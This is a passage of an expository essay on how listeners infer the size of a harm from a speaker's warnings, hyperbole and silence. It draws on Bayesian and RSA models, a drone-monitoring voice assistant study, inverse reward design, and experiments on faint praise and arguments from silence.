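The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose he assigned a probability of 0.5 to the battery's true level, and the alert leads him to give the battery level 0.8 of his attention. His new probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. If he gives it no attention, he keeps his old belief even if it is out of date.

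The reward at each step is the sum of the probabilities that the operator gives to the true values of all the critical properties. Accurate beliefs about safe properties add nothing to it. Early alerts tend to produce more total reward than late ones because the operator has the right belief for more steps.

The planner compares the possible message sequences for the seven steps and chooses the one with the highest total reward. During the later steps of a long message, the assistant cannot start another message and the operator learns nothing new.

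An invented five-step case shows the trade-off. One drone's battery and another's rotor are both critical from the start. The operator assigns a probability of 0.5 to the battery's true level but only 0.1 to the rotor's true state. The assistant has time for one full alert and one short one. A full alert directs all his attention to the right property. The short alert "battery" directs 0.8 of it there, because he already suspects that battery, while "rotor" directs only 0.25, because he cannot tell which of the four drones it refers to. His beliefs change only when a message starts.

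| Sequence | Reward from battery | Reward from rotor | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full battery alert, then "rotor" | 5.0 | 0.95 | 5.95 |
| "Rotor", then full battery alert | 4.0 | 1.63 | 5.63 |
| "Battery", then full rotor alert | 4.5 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| Full rotor alert, then "battery" | 3.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 |

The best sequence starts with the long alert and uses it for the problem the operator does not expect. A speaker who looked only at the current step would have no reason to shorten an alert, since a full alert is always at least as informative as a short one and the steps lost to it come later.

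### What the simulations can show

Das and colleagues ran 800 simulated trials, each with two to four critical properties, and varied how much the simulated operator knew at the start. They compared the full planner with three simpler versions. One planned ahead but treated all operators alike, another tracked what each operator believed but chose messages without looking ahead, and the simplest did neither. The full planner earned more reward than all three. Planning and belief tracking each helped, and they helped slightly more in combination. The advantage was largest when problems were numerous or arose close together.

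In one trial, four properties became critical at the third step. The simplest version stayed silent for two steps, gave a full alert about drone 1's wind speed, and then had room only for the word "distance". The full planner used the first two steps to start warning about drone 4's altitude before it became critical. It then gave a full alert about drone 3 entering a no-fly zone and finished with a beep. The full planner earned a total reward of 11.24, compared with 5.29 for the simplest version.

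The full planner was very unlikely to lose this comparison, because it searched for the sequence with the highest reward and Das and colleagues then scored it by that same reward. The simulated operators also responded exactly as the planner's model predicted, and the planner had full information about their beliefs and about everything that would go wrong over the next seven steps. The simulations measure how much planning helps under these conditions, but they can't show whether a real operator would understand the word "altitude" while three other things were going wrong.

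The planner also classes each property as either critical or not and counts all critical properties the same, so it cannot give priority to the worse of two harms. Suppose that, in the invented case, the battery failure would do ten times as much damage as the rotor fault. If the reward reflected this, the full battery alert followed by "rotor" would score highest, at 50.95, and the previous best sequence would score lowest, at 38. Das and colleagues suggest adding levels of urgency in future work, to distinguish a slowly draining battery from a sudden rotor failure. For now, a guide who used their planner would decide in advance which hazards were serious enough to count, and then treat the nettles and the rotten plank alike if both were included.

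### Testing the planner on people

Das then worked with Vera Demberg and Anna Maria Feit to test the planner on people in *Must AI Spell It Out?*. They recruited participants online to supervise four simulated drones and click on any reading that became critical. The screen showed 24 numbers that changed every 2.25 seconds, with no colours or flashing to mark the critical ones. Each participant worked through 20 scenes of about 17 seconds with help from a voice assistant. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plans before they ran it, and analysed the results of 114 people.

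The planner assisted 58 participants. The other 56 had a baseline assistant that announced each problem in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time and could only beep. Before each scene, participants saw a briefing that covered either 75 percent or 30 percent of the problems to come. Only the planner took the briefing into account.

| | Planner | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
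| Problems detected, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems detected after the fuller briefing | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Problems detected after the thinner briefing | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Unbriefed problems that the assistant mentioned | 94.1% | 38.3% |
| Briefed problems that the assistant mentioned | 55.4% | 75.0% |

The overall gain of 7.3 percentage points came almost entirely from scenes with the thinner briefing. After the fuller briefing, the difference was 3.3 points, which could be due to chance. With the planner, participants did about equally well after either briefing.

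The simulations had suggested the reverse. In them, tracking the operator's beliefs helped most when he already knew a lot, because he could then understand short alerts. In the experiment, which problems the planner announced probably mattered more than how short its alerts were. The baseline spent much of its time on problems that participants already expected, and it announced none of the 332 problems in the last two steps at which any arose. Participants caught 47.3 percent of these late problems. The planner announced 83.2 percent of its late problems, and participants caught 89.5 percent of all its late problems. A good briefing made up for many of the baseline's omissions, so people who had one had less to gain from a better assistant.

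Participants also coped well with the planner's short alerts, which left them more to work out but saved time overall. A full alert took 2.8 seconds to speak on average, and a short one took 1.7. After a short alert ended, people needed 0.6 seconds longer to find a problem it referred to, but they still found it about half a second sooner because the alert was shorter. By the end of the scene, they had found a correct reading after 95.3 percent of short alerts and 97.9 percent of full ones.

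Participants' first click after a short alert was correct 92.7 percent of the time. Das and colleagues compare this with 29 percent for someone who went by the words alone, but the comparison makes the inference look more impressive than it was, because a participant who heard "battery low" could look at the four battery readings and see which was low. The better evidence is that participants also used what the briefing had told them. Among the readings an alert might refer to, they had 58 percent higher odds of first clicking one that they had expected to become critical, even after the researchers accounted for the numbers on the screen.

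The planner is built to give people accurate beliefs, but participants' beliefs at the end of a scene were no more accurate overall than with the baseline. Participants may have remembered each problem long enough to click on it and then forgotten it. One wrote that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". Such forgetting may not matter when a warning calls for immediate action, but it would matter for an operator who has to brief the next shift.

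The planner differed from the baseline in which problems it mentioned, when it mentioned them and how fully it described them, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these decisions. A third assistant that chose the same problems as the planner but always named them in full would have shown how much the short wording contributed. The researchers also controlled the briefings, so they could tell the planner what each participant had seen. In real use, an assistant would have to guess, and if it guessed wrong, it might say only "battery" to someone who had no idea which drone to check.

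Every critical problem counted the same, as in the simulations. The results therefore support choosing warnings by what the listener is missing, but they do not show whether speakers or assistants should leave out several minor warnings to make room for a serious one.

### When the speaker is a machine

A short alert works only if the listener is willing to infer what it leaves out, and people may be less willing to do this for a computer. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, asked 40 people to interpret messages that supposedly came from ChatGPT. In a typical round, the participant saw a red square, a red circle and a third object, and received the message "red". ChatGPT could have said "circle", but the game had no word for "square", so the square was more likely to be the one meant, as in Frank and Goodman's game. Participants divided 100 points among the objects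 to show what they thought ChatGPT meant.

Participants gave the equivalent of the square 60.4 points on average, while a literal reading of the message would give it 50. In an earlier experiment with the same game, people gave it 70.8 when they believed the speaker was an adult and 56.8 when they believed it was a four-year-old. So participants read ChatGPT's messages more like a small child's than an adult's. Yet when asked how likely ChatGPT was to be capable of choosing the best message, they answered 4.05 out of 5 on average.

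Part of this mismatch may arise because the researchers explained the reasoning before asking for the rating, so participants who had not worked it out themselves could still credit ChatGPT with knowing it. Mayn and colleagues also suggest that people might believe ChatGPT can choose its words carefully without believing that it did so for them.

Listeners seem to need such a belief before they consider what else the speaker could have said. In *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages* (2025), Mayn, Duff and colleagues told participants that a simple program picked a true message at random. Even then, if there is no word for "square", the program would always describe a green square as "green" but would describe a green triangle as "triangle" half the time, so the message "green" should favour the square by two to one. Of the 79 people in the analysis, only one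 came close to this ratio in the first half of the experiment. Most split their points equally between the two shapes, and practice at listing the available messages did not help.

The drone planner's imagined operator reasons about just such a random speaker, but this matters very little because every drone property can be described in the same few ways. The unused messages therefore do not favour one property over another, and the operator can work out what "battery" means by recalling which battery he expected to fail. Participants in the drone experiment were evidently able to do that. They also had more reason to see the assistant as a partner, since their instructions said it was there to help and had received the same briefing. They did not rate the planner as more competent or trustworthy than the baseline, so this kind of cooperation does not seem to require an unusually high opinion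 of the machine.

Other evidence suggests that people do not withhold cooperation from machines in general. In *How humans process language (they think) is machine generated*, participants tended to believe sentences labelled as AI-generated and to accept what those sentences presupposed, even when they considered the source unreliable. They treated an unreliable human in much the same way. However, the ChatGPT experiment tested whether people work out why a speaker chose one sentence over another, which is probably harder than accepting what a sentence presupposes.

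In a doctoral dissertation, Mayn argues that listeners may put less effort into interpretation when they doubt that the speaker is competent or cooperative. A terse warning may save words but serve such a listener worse than a fuller one. One participant who had worked with the planner wanted it to name the drone in trouble whenever it could identify it, and complained that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down".

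## How can a listener infer the size of a harm from a warning?

A listener who believes that the guide chose her words carefully can infer from a warning how bad the harm would be. Suppose that on a clear day the walker is about to take the path with the loose step, the wasps' nest and the cliff. Assume for now that he knows every number in the guide's calculation except the loss from being stung, which he thinks is equally likely to be 2 (the same as a turned ankle) or 10.

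To apply Bayes' rule, he needs the probability that she would mention the wasps in each case. If the loss is 10, that probability is 0.65, as before. If the loss is 2, the warning is worth only 0.3, which is less than the 0.6 it costs, and the probability falls to 0.14. So when she does mention the wasps:

P(loss = 10 | "wasps") = (0.5 × 0.65) / (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.14) = 0.82

The probability he assigns to the larger loss rises from 0.50 to 0.82, although she said nothing about how bad the stings are. If β were 4 instead of 2, it would rise to 0.93, because a more reliable guide is less likely to use her remark on a minor hazard. If β were zero, it would stay at 0.50.

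The walker's inference also depends on which warning the speaker passes over. In fog, the cliff warning is worth 2.5, so she would rarely warn about the wasps instead. But she would do so about ten times as often if the loss from the wasps were 10 as if it were 2, so hearing the wasp warning would bring the walker's probability that the loss is 10 to 0.91.

### What one warning cannot show

The walker usually won't know the other numbers, and he can't work out some of them from the guide's choice. Her rule uses only the product of the loss and the drop in the probability of harm. A warning is worth 1.5 if it lowers the probability of a loss of 10 by 0.15, or the probability of a loss of 3 by 0.5, and she mentions the wasps with probability 0.65 in both cases. If the walker thought these two explanations equally likely before she spoke, he should still think so after hearing the same warning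 a thousand times. This matters if he wants to use the loss for another decision, such as whether to bring children who ignore warnings.

The cost of speaking causes a similar problem. Under the softmax rule, the odds that she mentions the wasps instead of staying silent satisfy:

ln [P(wasps) / P(silence)] = β × (drop × loss − cost)

Suppose the walker knows that these odds are about 6 to 1. He divides their logarithm, 1.8, by β to get 0.9, adds the cost of 0.6 to get a value of 1.5, and divides that by the drop of 0.15 to get a loss of 10. The same steps give a loss of 14 if he thinks the cost of speaking is 1.2, and 6 if he thinks it is zero. Even in the first case, he can learn at most that a stinging is about 17 times as bad as whatever she gives up by speaking, because her choices would stay the same if every loss and the cost were multiplied by ten and β were divided by ten.

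Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer a reward function from someone's behaviour, have studied this kind of ambiguity in detail. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a fixed β, adding the same amount to every option's value is the only change to those values that leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes the usual remedy of fixing a reference point, like the zero that the guide gave to silence. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the ambiguity "a fact about the model", meaning that a better estimation method would not remove it.

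Even with the right cost and the right drop, a single warning reveals little about how large a serious harm is. Suppose the walker initially considers six possible losses equally likely.

| Loss from a stinging | Chance that the guide mentions the wasps | Walker's probability before | Walker's probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.167 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.167 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.167 | 0.160 |
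| 20 | 0.97 | 0.167 | 0.240 |
| 50 | above 0.999 | 0.167 | 0.247 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.167 | 0.247 |

The guide is almost certain to mention the wasps if the loss is 20, so she is hardly more likely to mention them if it is 50 or 100, and the walker can't tell these losses apart from her warning. The warning raises his probability that the loss is at least 10 from 0.67 to 0.89, but it barely changes how likely he thinks the large losses are relative to one another.

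A warning therefore gives the listener a rough lower bound on the loss. If the guide always made the best remark, the bound would be exact. She would warn about the wasps rather than the step only if 0.15 times the loss from the wasps exceeded 0.8, so that loss would have to be above 5.3. In fog, she would have to prefer warning about the wasps to warning about the cliff, which would raise the bound to 16.7. With β at 2, the bound is only approximate because she sometimes mentions a minor hazard.

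### More choices, other listeners and known costs

Suppose a ticket seller at the trailhead hears the guide speak to a hundred walkers. She warns 65 of them about the wasps and says nothing to 11. If he knows β, the cost and the drop, he can estimate the loss from these two counts as 10, give or take about 2. Repetition helps because he can estimate her probabilities, which he couldn't do from a single choice. But if she warns all hundred walkers about the wasps, he can again infer only a lower bound on the loss. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes the limit of this approach for AI systems that learn from people's choices between two sequences of events. With unlimited comparisons from a softmax chooser, such a system can determine the total reward of each sequence, up to a constant, but may not be able to determine the rewards of the separate steps. Similarly, if the ticket seller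 doesn't know the drop, he can find the value of the warning but not the separate loss and drop that produce it.

An observer who doesn't know the guide's cost of speaking can cancel it out by comparing how often she warns walkers with different knowledge. On a clear day, when walkers can see the cliff, she mentions it about 0.8 times as often as she stays silent. In fog, she mentions it about 45 times as often as she stays silent. The logarithms of these odds are −0.2 and 3.8, a difference of 4, and dividing by β = 2 gives 2. Since the cost of speaking is the same on both days, the warning must be worth 2 units more in fog. If accident records show that it prevents 0.002 more falls per walker in fog than on a clear day, the loss from a fall is 2 divided by 0.002, or 1,000 units. An observer who had watched her only on clear days might have concluded that she didn't consider the cliff very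 dangerous.

Varying the cost itself would be even more useful. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) prove in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can never identify someone's rewards by watching them do a single task, but can find them quickly by choosing the tasks. In their setup, a person can stay in a situation or leave for a reference point worth zero. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty to staying and sees what the person does. If they leave, the situation must be worth no more to them than the penalty, and each answer halves the range of possible values.

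For the guide, this would mean varying the effort needed to mention the wasps until she stopped. If the warning is worth somewhere between 0 and 16, ten of her choices would narrow that range to about 0.016. That assumes she always makes the best choice. At β = 2 she sometimes wouldn't, so the ticket seller would have to try each level of effort several times. Her errors would help estimate β, because a larger β makes her warnings drop off more sharply around the break-even point. Requiring more effort would also make the lower bound more informative, since a guide who runs half a mile after a walker to tell him about the wasps reveals much more about the harm than one who mentions them while stamping his ticket.

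Most listeners can't set prices. When the learner has to take tasks as they come, Amin and colleagues cannot in general guarantee that it will find the rewards, but they can limit the number of serious mistakes it makes. This limit grows roughly with the square of the number of features that matter.

### "Those wasps will kill you"

The guide can also show how bad a hazard is through her choice of words. If she tells the walker that the wasps will kill him, he probably won't believe her, but he is unlikely to ignore the warning either. The standard RSA model can't explain this response. Its speaker never says anything false, so a listener who hears "kill" has to conclude that the wasps are deadly.

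Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, solve this by giving the speaker more than one thing she might want to convey. Besides the state of the world s, she has an attitude a, such as being annoyed by a price. Her goal g picks out which of these she wants the listener to get right, and the model scores her only on that:

S₁(u | s, a, g) ∝ L₀(g(s, a) | u) · e^(−C(u))

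L₀ is the probability that the literal listener forms the right belief about whatever g picks out. If the speaker only wants to convey her attitude, a false statement can be the best choice, because a literal listener who believed it would correctly conclude that she was annoyed. The pragmatic listener does not know her goal, so he infers the goal, the state and the attitude together.

In the wasp example, suppose a nest can be a nuisance, painful or deadly. One in ten nuisance nests, half of the painful ones and all of the deadly ones would alarm the guide. She is equally likely to want to report the danger or to convey her alarm. She has three equally easy remarks to choose from, "They're a nuisance", "They'll hurt" and "They'll kill you". If she is reporting the danger, she picks the accurate remark. If she is alarmed and wants to show it, she chooses each remark in proportion to the chance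 of alarm it implies (0.1, 0.5 and 1), so she says "They'll kill you" with probability 1/1.6, or 0.625.

| | Before | After "They'll hurt" | After "They'll kill you" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuisance | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Painful | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Deadly | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.11 |
| Guide is alarmed | 0.23 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The walker who hears "They'll kill you" mostly takes it to mean that the stings are painful, because he is sure that the guide is alarmed and a painful nest is the most likely reason. But he still gives the literal meaning a probability of 0.11. If the loss from a deadly nest is 1,000, like the cliff, the loss from a painful one is 10 and the loss from a nuisance is 2, the warning raises his expected loss from about 14 to about 114. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the nest is deadly.

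How far a walker discounts the guide's warning depends on what he already believed. A walker with an allergy might start with a probability of 0.2 for a deadly nest and 0.4 for each of the others, and the warning would raise his probability of a deadly nest to 0.68. The discount also depends on what alarms the guide. If every nest alarmed her, "They'll kill you" would leave the first walker's probability of a painful nest at about 0.28 and raise his probability of a deadly one only to 0.04.

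Kao and colleagues tested their model on prices. In one experiment, 120 people read about someone who had bought a kettle, a watch or a laptop and told a friend what it cost. The participants rated how likely various prices were to be the real one. The less plausible the stated price was for that item, the more they treated it as an exaggeration, and the model's predictions correlated with their average answers at 0.97. A version of the model without the speaker's goals predicted only literal interpretations.

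A second experiment bears more directly on warnings. 160 people learned both the real price and what the buyer said, and rated how likely he was to think the item too expensive. For the same real price, they rated this as more likely when he had exaggerated. The model's correlation with the ratings was lower in this experiment, at 0.78, but the ratings were noisy. The averages from two halves of the participants correlated at only 0.83.

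Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, explain the same data without modelling the speaker's attitude. Their listener considers whether the speaker is being literal, exaggerating, understating or rounding, and adjusts the number accordingly. Their model fits slightly worse than Kao and colleagues' on prices, with an average error of 0.047 against 0.044, and slightly better on ironic remarks about the weather. These differences are too small to settle which account is right. Attitude is still useful to someone interpreting a warning, because it connects the guide's strong language to the harm she expects.

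Background knowledge alone does not produce these readings. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) gave the price scenarios to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now long superseded. The models' estimates of what things cost and which prices people find expensive were close to those of human participants. But the models took exaggerated prices too literally, and their readings correlated with people's at only 0.37 to 0.53. Showing them one example of RSA reasoning raised the correlation to 0.56 to 0.60.

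The buyer in these stories has no reason to manipulate his friend, but a guide may exaggerate to make a walker slow down. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* distinguishes honest hyperbole, which makes a speaker's attitude clearer, from dishonest hyperbole, which emphasises something that need not be true. If the guide gets people to slow down by telling everyone that the wasps will kill them, the walker should discount both her literal claim and the alarm she expresses.

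### When the message is an objective

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same inference to the objectives that engineers write for robots. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't consider that there might be lava, so her objective gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the objective literally may drive into any lava it encounters.

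Their proposal is to treat the written objective as evidence about what Alice wants. She chose it with certain environments in mind, and she was more likely to choose it if it would lead to good behaviour there:

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in the environments she had in mind)

This is the combined speaker's rule without the message-cost term. Alice corresponds to the guide, and the robot to the walker. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also draw this comparison, describing their method as a model of "pragmatic reward interpretation".

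The robot now considers that Alice might think lava is terrible or might not mind it. There was no lava in the environments she had in mind, so she would have been equally likely to write this objective in either case. The robot therefore can't learn from the objective how she feels about lava, just as the walker couldn't learn from the wasp warning whether the loss was 50 or 100. It keeps both possibilities open, plans for the worse one, and goes round the lava.

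In simulations, Alice's training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while 5 percent of each test map was lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the objective literally. This held even when they had no lava detector and saw each kind of terrain only as a pattern of 50 sensor readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

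A robot that avoids everything its designer did not foresee will also avoid what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold", so they suggest that it ask the designer follow-up questions instead. Planning for the worst case also brings back the problem of deciding which reward should count as zero. Adding a constant to the reward of every option makes no difference to a robot that maximises its average reward. But if one option has a reward of zero under every possible objective, a robot that plans for the worst will take it unless another option is better under all of them. In their tests, the robots did best when zero was set to the average of what they would have encountered in training.

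In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) extend inverse reward design from written objectives to ordinary remarks. They show that a pragmatic listener does inverse reward design if he knows how many of his future choices the speaker has in mind. Their listener can learn about rewards when the speaker names an action to take (an instruction) or says how good or bad some feature is (a description). They tested this only in simulations.

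### Learning preferences from flight requests

In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) tried this kind of inference on descriptions that people wrote. They paired online workers to play a flight-booking game. One player, the user, received secret preferences, expressed as weights between −1 and 1 on eight features such as price, airline and number of stops. Both players saw three flights, and the user described the one they wanted. In later rounds, with new flights, the other player could either guess the user's choice or ask for another description. Wrong guesses lost points for both players, so users had a reason to describe their general preferences as well as the flight they wanted.

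Suppose a user asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. The choice alone suggests that they may like JetBlue, high prices or both. The wording suggests that the airline matters to them, but leaves open how they feel about high prices. Lin and colleagues modelled a speaker who gives equal weight to getting the listener to pick the right flight now and describing the preferences behind the choice. They then used Bayes' rule to infer those preferences.

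The players produced 2,568 messages in 813 games. Lin and colleagues set aside the 91 highest-scoring games for testing and measured how often the inferred preferences led to the right choice among three new flights.

| Method | Correct flight chosen |
| --- | --- |
| Picking at random | 33.3% |
| Learning only from which flight the user meant | 52.8% |
| Learning only from how the user described their preferences | 57.8% |
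| Learning from both | 59.1% |
| Knowing two of the eight weights exactly | 51.5% |
| Knowing three of the eight weights exactly | 60.2% |

Using both the wording and the choice of flight was almost as good as knowing three of the eight weights. Most of the benefit came from the wording, and adding the choice of flight gained only 1.3 percentage points. The test used the games in which players had communicated best, so these figures may be too optimistic for ordinary conversation.

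Users tended to mention the features with the most extreme weights, as the walker assumes when he takes the mention of a hazard as a sign that it is serious. This tendency made their words most useful at the start of a game, when the model had little information. Later, users often repeated themselves, while each new choice of flight still gave some information about every feature. However, the game did not test what people mention when they have time for only one thing, because users could write as much as they liked. The game also assigned users their preferences and involved no danger.

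People learn from choices alone, though less than they could. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler version of the game in which the user said nothing and the assistant saw only which flights the user picked. Over five rounds, people playing the assistant got better at predicting the user's choice, but they remained much less accurate than a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. Most of the language models tested hardly improved after the first round.

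Qiu and colleagues then trained some of the models to imitate the Bayesian program, including its early mistakes, and this worked better than training them on the correct answers. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. One of the imitating models they tested matched the program's recommendation 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a version trained on correct answers. After only one or two choices, the evidence often does not point to the correct answer, and a model that learns to give that answer anyway does not learn how much to conclude from the evidence.

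## What does silence about a hazard imply?

The walker can also learn from the guide's silence about the wasps. Silence is one of her options, so he can apply Bayes' rule to it as he would to any remark. Suppose again that the day is clear and that he knows everything except whether the loss from being stung is 2 or 10, which he thinks equally likely.

| What the guide says | Probability if the loss is 2 | Probability if the loss is 10 | Walker's probability that the loss is 10, afterwards |
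| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wasps | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Step | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Cliff | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Nothing | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

If the guide says nothing about the wasps, the probability the listener gives to the larger loss falls from 0.50 to 0.29. Silence is weaker evidence than a warning, because even a guide who knows that the stings are bad does not mention them about a third of the time. The warning multiplies the odds of the larger loss by about 4.5, while silence divides them by about 2.4.

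"Mind the step" and silence lower the walker's probability that the loss from a sting is 10 rather than 2 by the same amount. This is because the softmax rule divides every option's weight by the same total. If the loss is 10 instead of 2, the weight of the wasp warning rises from 0.55 to 6.05 and the other weights stay the same. The total therefore rises from 3.86 to 9.36, and the probability of every other option falls to 41 percent of what it was. Bayes' rule uses only this ratio, so the walker draws the same conclusion about the wasps whichever of the other options the speaker chooses.

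This is hard to believe of a real guide. A guide who says "mind the step" shows that she is paying attention and is willing to mention a hazard as minor as a turned ankle, whereas a silent guide may be distracted. Suppose the walker thinks there is an even chance that she is too distracted to speak. Her silence then lowers his probability only to 0.47, but "mind the step" still lowers it to 0.29, because a distracted guide would not have said it. Economists use the same formula to predict what people buy, and call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They have long known that it fails when some options are more alike than others. Warnings are more like each other than like silence, so a guide who first decides whether to speak and then picks a topic would probably violate it.

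### Silence about very serious harms

A warning gives the walker a rough lower bound on the loss, and silence gives him a rough upper bound. The upper bound can be very tight, because the guide would hardly ever fail to mention a serious hazard. Suppose he starts with the same six equally likely losses, and she doesn't mention the wasps. The last column allows for a 5 percent chance that she doesn't know about the nest.

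| Loss from a stinging | Before | After, if she certainly knows about the nest | After, if there is a 5 percent chance that she doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.167 | 0.014 | 0.035 |
| 50 | 0.167 | 0.000002 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.167 | below 0.000001 | 0.023 |

If the listener is sure that the speaker would know about the hazard, her silence lets him practically rule out a loss of 50 or more. A small doubt about her knowledge raises the probability of such a loss from about two in a million to nearly one in twenty. For minor harms, the same doubt makes little difference. So the worse the possible harm, the more his reassurance depends on how sure he is that she would have known about it, and the less on how carefully she chooses her words.

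### When is silence good evidence?

Historians call this kind of inference an argument from silence. A chronicle that omits a battle is evidence against the battle only if the chronicler would probably have heard of it and written it down. The walker's inference is sound if the guide knew about the nest, thought the walker didn't, had room to mention it and cared whether the walker got stung. The next table again uses two possible losses, 2 and 10, and shows the effect of weakening these conditions one at a time.

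| Situation | Walker's probability that the loss is 10, if she doesn't mention the wasps |
| --- | --- |
| All four conditions hold | 0.29 |
| There is only an even chance that she knows about the nest | 0.42 |
| She thinks he is already watching for wasps, so a warning would lower his chance of a stinging by only 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Fog hides the cliff, so a more valuable warning competes for her one remark | 0.47 |
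| She gives his injuries a tenth of their usual weight | 0.49 |

Letting her say more has the opposite effect. If she can make any number of remarks, each with an utterance cost of 0.6, leaving out the wasps lowers his probability that there are wasps to 0.18. Whether she mentions the step then makes no difference to that probability, because giving one warning no longer prevents her from giving the other.

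In the cliff example, the walker learns little from silence about an obvious danger. Suppose that on a clear day he can see the edge but not what is below it. A fall might have a loss of 1,000, or a loss of 10 if there is a broad ledge just out of sight, and he thinks these equally likely. The guide's silence lowers the probability of the larger loss only from 0.50 to 0.49, because she would rarely mention a visible cliff in either case. In fog, her silence lowers it to 0.14.

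The drone experiment in *Must AI Spell It Out?* provides data on how much a user can infer from an assistant's silence. Both assistants made only true statements, so neither would call a safe reading critical. The planner failed to mention 5.9 percent of the problems that were missing from a participant's briefing and 44.6 percent of those that were in it. Its silence about a reading therefore divides the odds that the reading is critical by about 17 if the briefing left it out, but only by about 2.2 if the briefing included it. For the baseline assistant, which ignored the briefing, silence divides the odds by 1.6 if the briefing left the reading out and by 4 if it included it. A user who switched assistants would have to relearn what silence meant.

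These figures show only what users could infer. Das and colleagues point out that the simulation leaves out the possibility that the speaker has overlooked something. A real user might mistake a deliberate omission for an oversight and then trust the assistant less.

### Damned by faint praise

People notice when someone leaves out what they expected to hear. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, studied a puzzle about letters of reference. If a mathematics teacher writes only that James is punctual and polite, readers tend to think less of James, although these are good qualities and Bayes' rule seems to imply that good news can't lower their opinion of him.

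Their solution is to count what the teacher didn't write as evidence. Let h be the hypothesis that James is good at mathematics. The teacher can say that he is, say that he isn't, or say nothing about it, which they call n. Readers should lower their opinion whenever

P(n | h) < P(n | not h)

For example, suppose the teacher would leave out James's mathematical ability with probability 0.2 if he were good at mathematics and 0.9 if he weren't. A reader who started with a 0.5 probability that James is good at mathematics should lower it to 0.18 when the letter doesn't mention his ability. If the letter came from a tutor who hardly knows James, the two probabilities of leaving it out might be 0.85 and 0.95, and the reader should lower the 0.5 only to 0.47.

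Harris and colleagues tested this on 95 students at Cardiff University. The students read James's application to study mathematics and rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place. They then read that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". Their ratings fell when this came from a teacher who had taught him mathematics throughout his last two years of school, but did not change reliably when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. When the teacher had first praised James's mathematical ability in detail, the remark about punctuality raised his rating, since the teacher was no longer leaving out anything important.

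The difference between the teacher and the tutor was only just statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test. The students estimated how likely each writer was to leave out James's ability. Of the 62 who read only the faint praise and gave estimates, 58 gave ones that satisfy the inequality. These 58 include most of those who read the tutor's letter, so the inequality alone does not explain why that letter had no reliable effect. The sizes of the estimates must matter too. Predictions from each student's own estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.43, which is respectable for individual answers and a model with no adjustable parameters. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, give the same explanation, that readers are responding to missing critical evidence.

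A referee wants to help James, so missing praise is bad news about him. Harris and colleagues note that listeners should draw the opposite inference when a speaker prefers to pass on bad news. The guide has this preference, so a faint warning from her should reassure the walker. If he has already noticed the loose step, he learns nothing about it from "mind the step", but because she didn't mention stings, his expected loss from them falls from 1.2 to 0.87.

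Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, tested several of the conditions together. In their model, a silent speaker may face a conflict between what she would like people to believe and the need to be accurate. If a finance minister would like to say that a tax reform worked but says nothing, the likely reason is that it didn't. The inference should be stronger if the speaker is well informed and if lying would have consequences.

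In their first study, 325 people read about politicians who ignored a question about a reform. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member of parliament, and the question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. A separate group estimated how knowledgeable, biased and constrained each politician was. The model used these estimates to predict the first group's average conclusions in each of the eight versions of the story, and it accounted for 98 percent of the variation in those averages.

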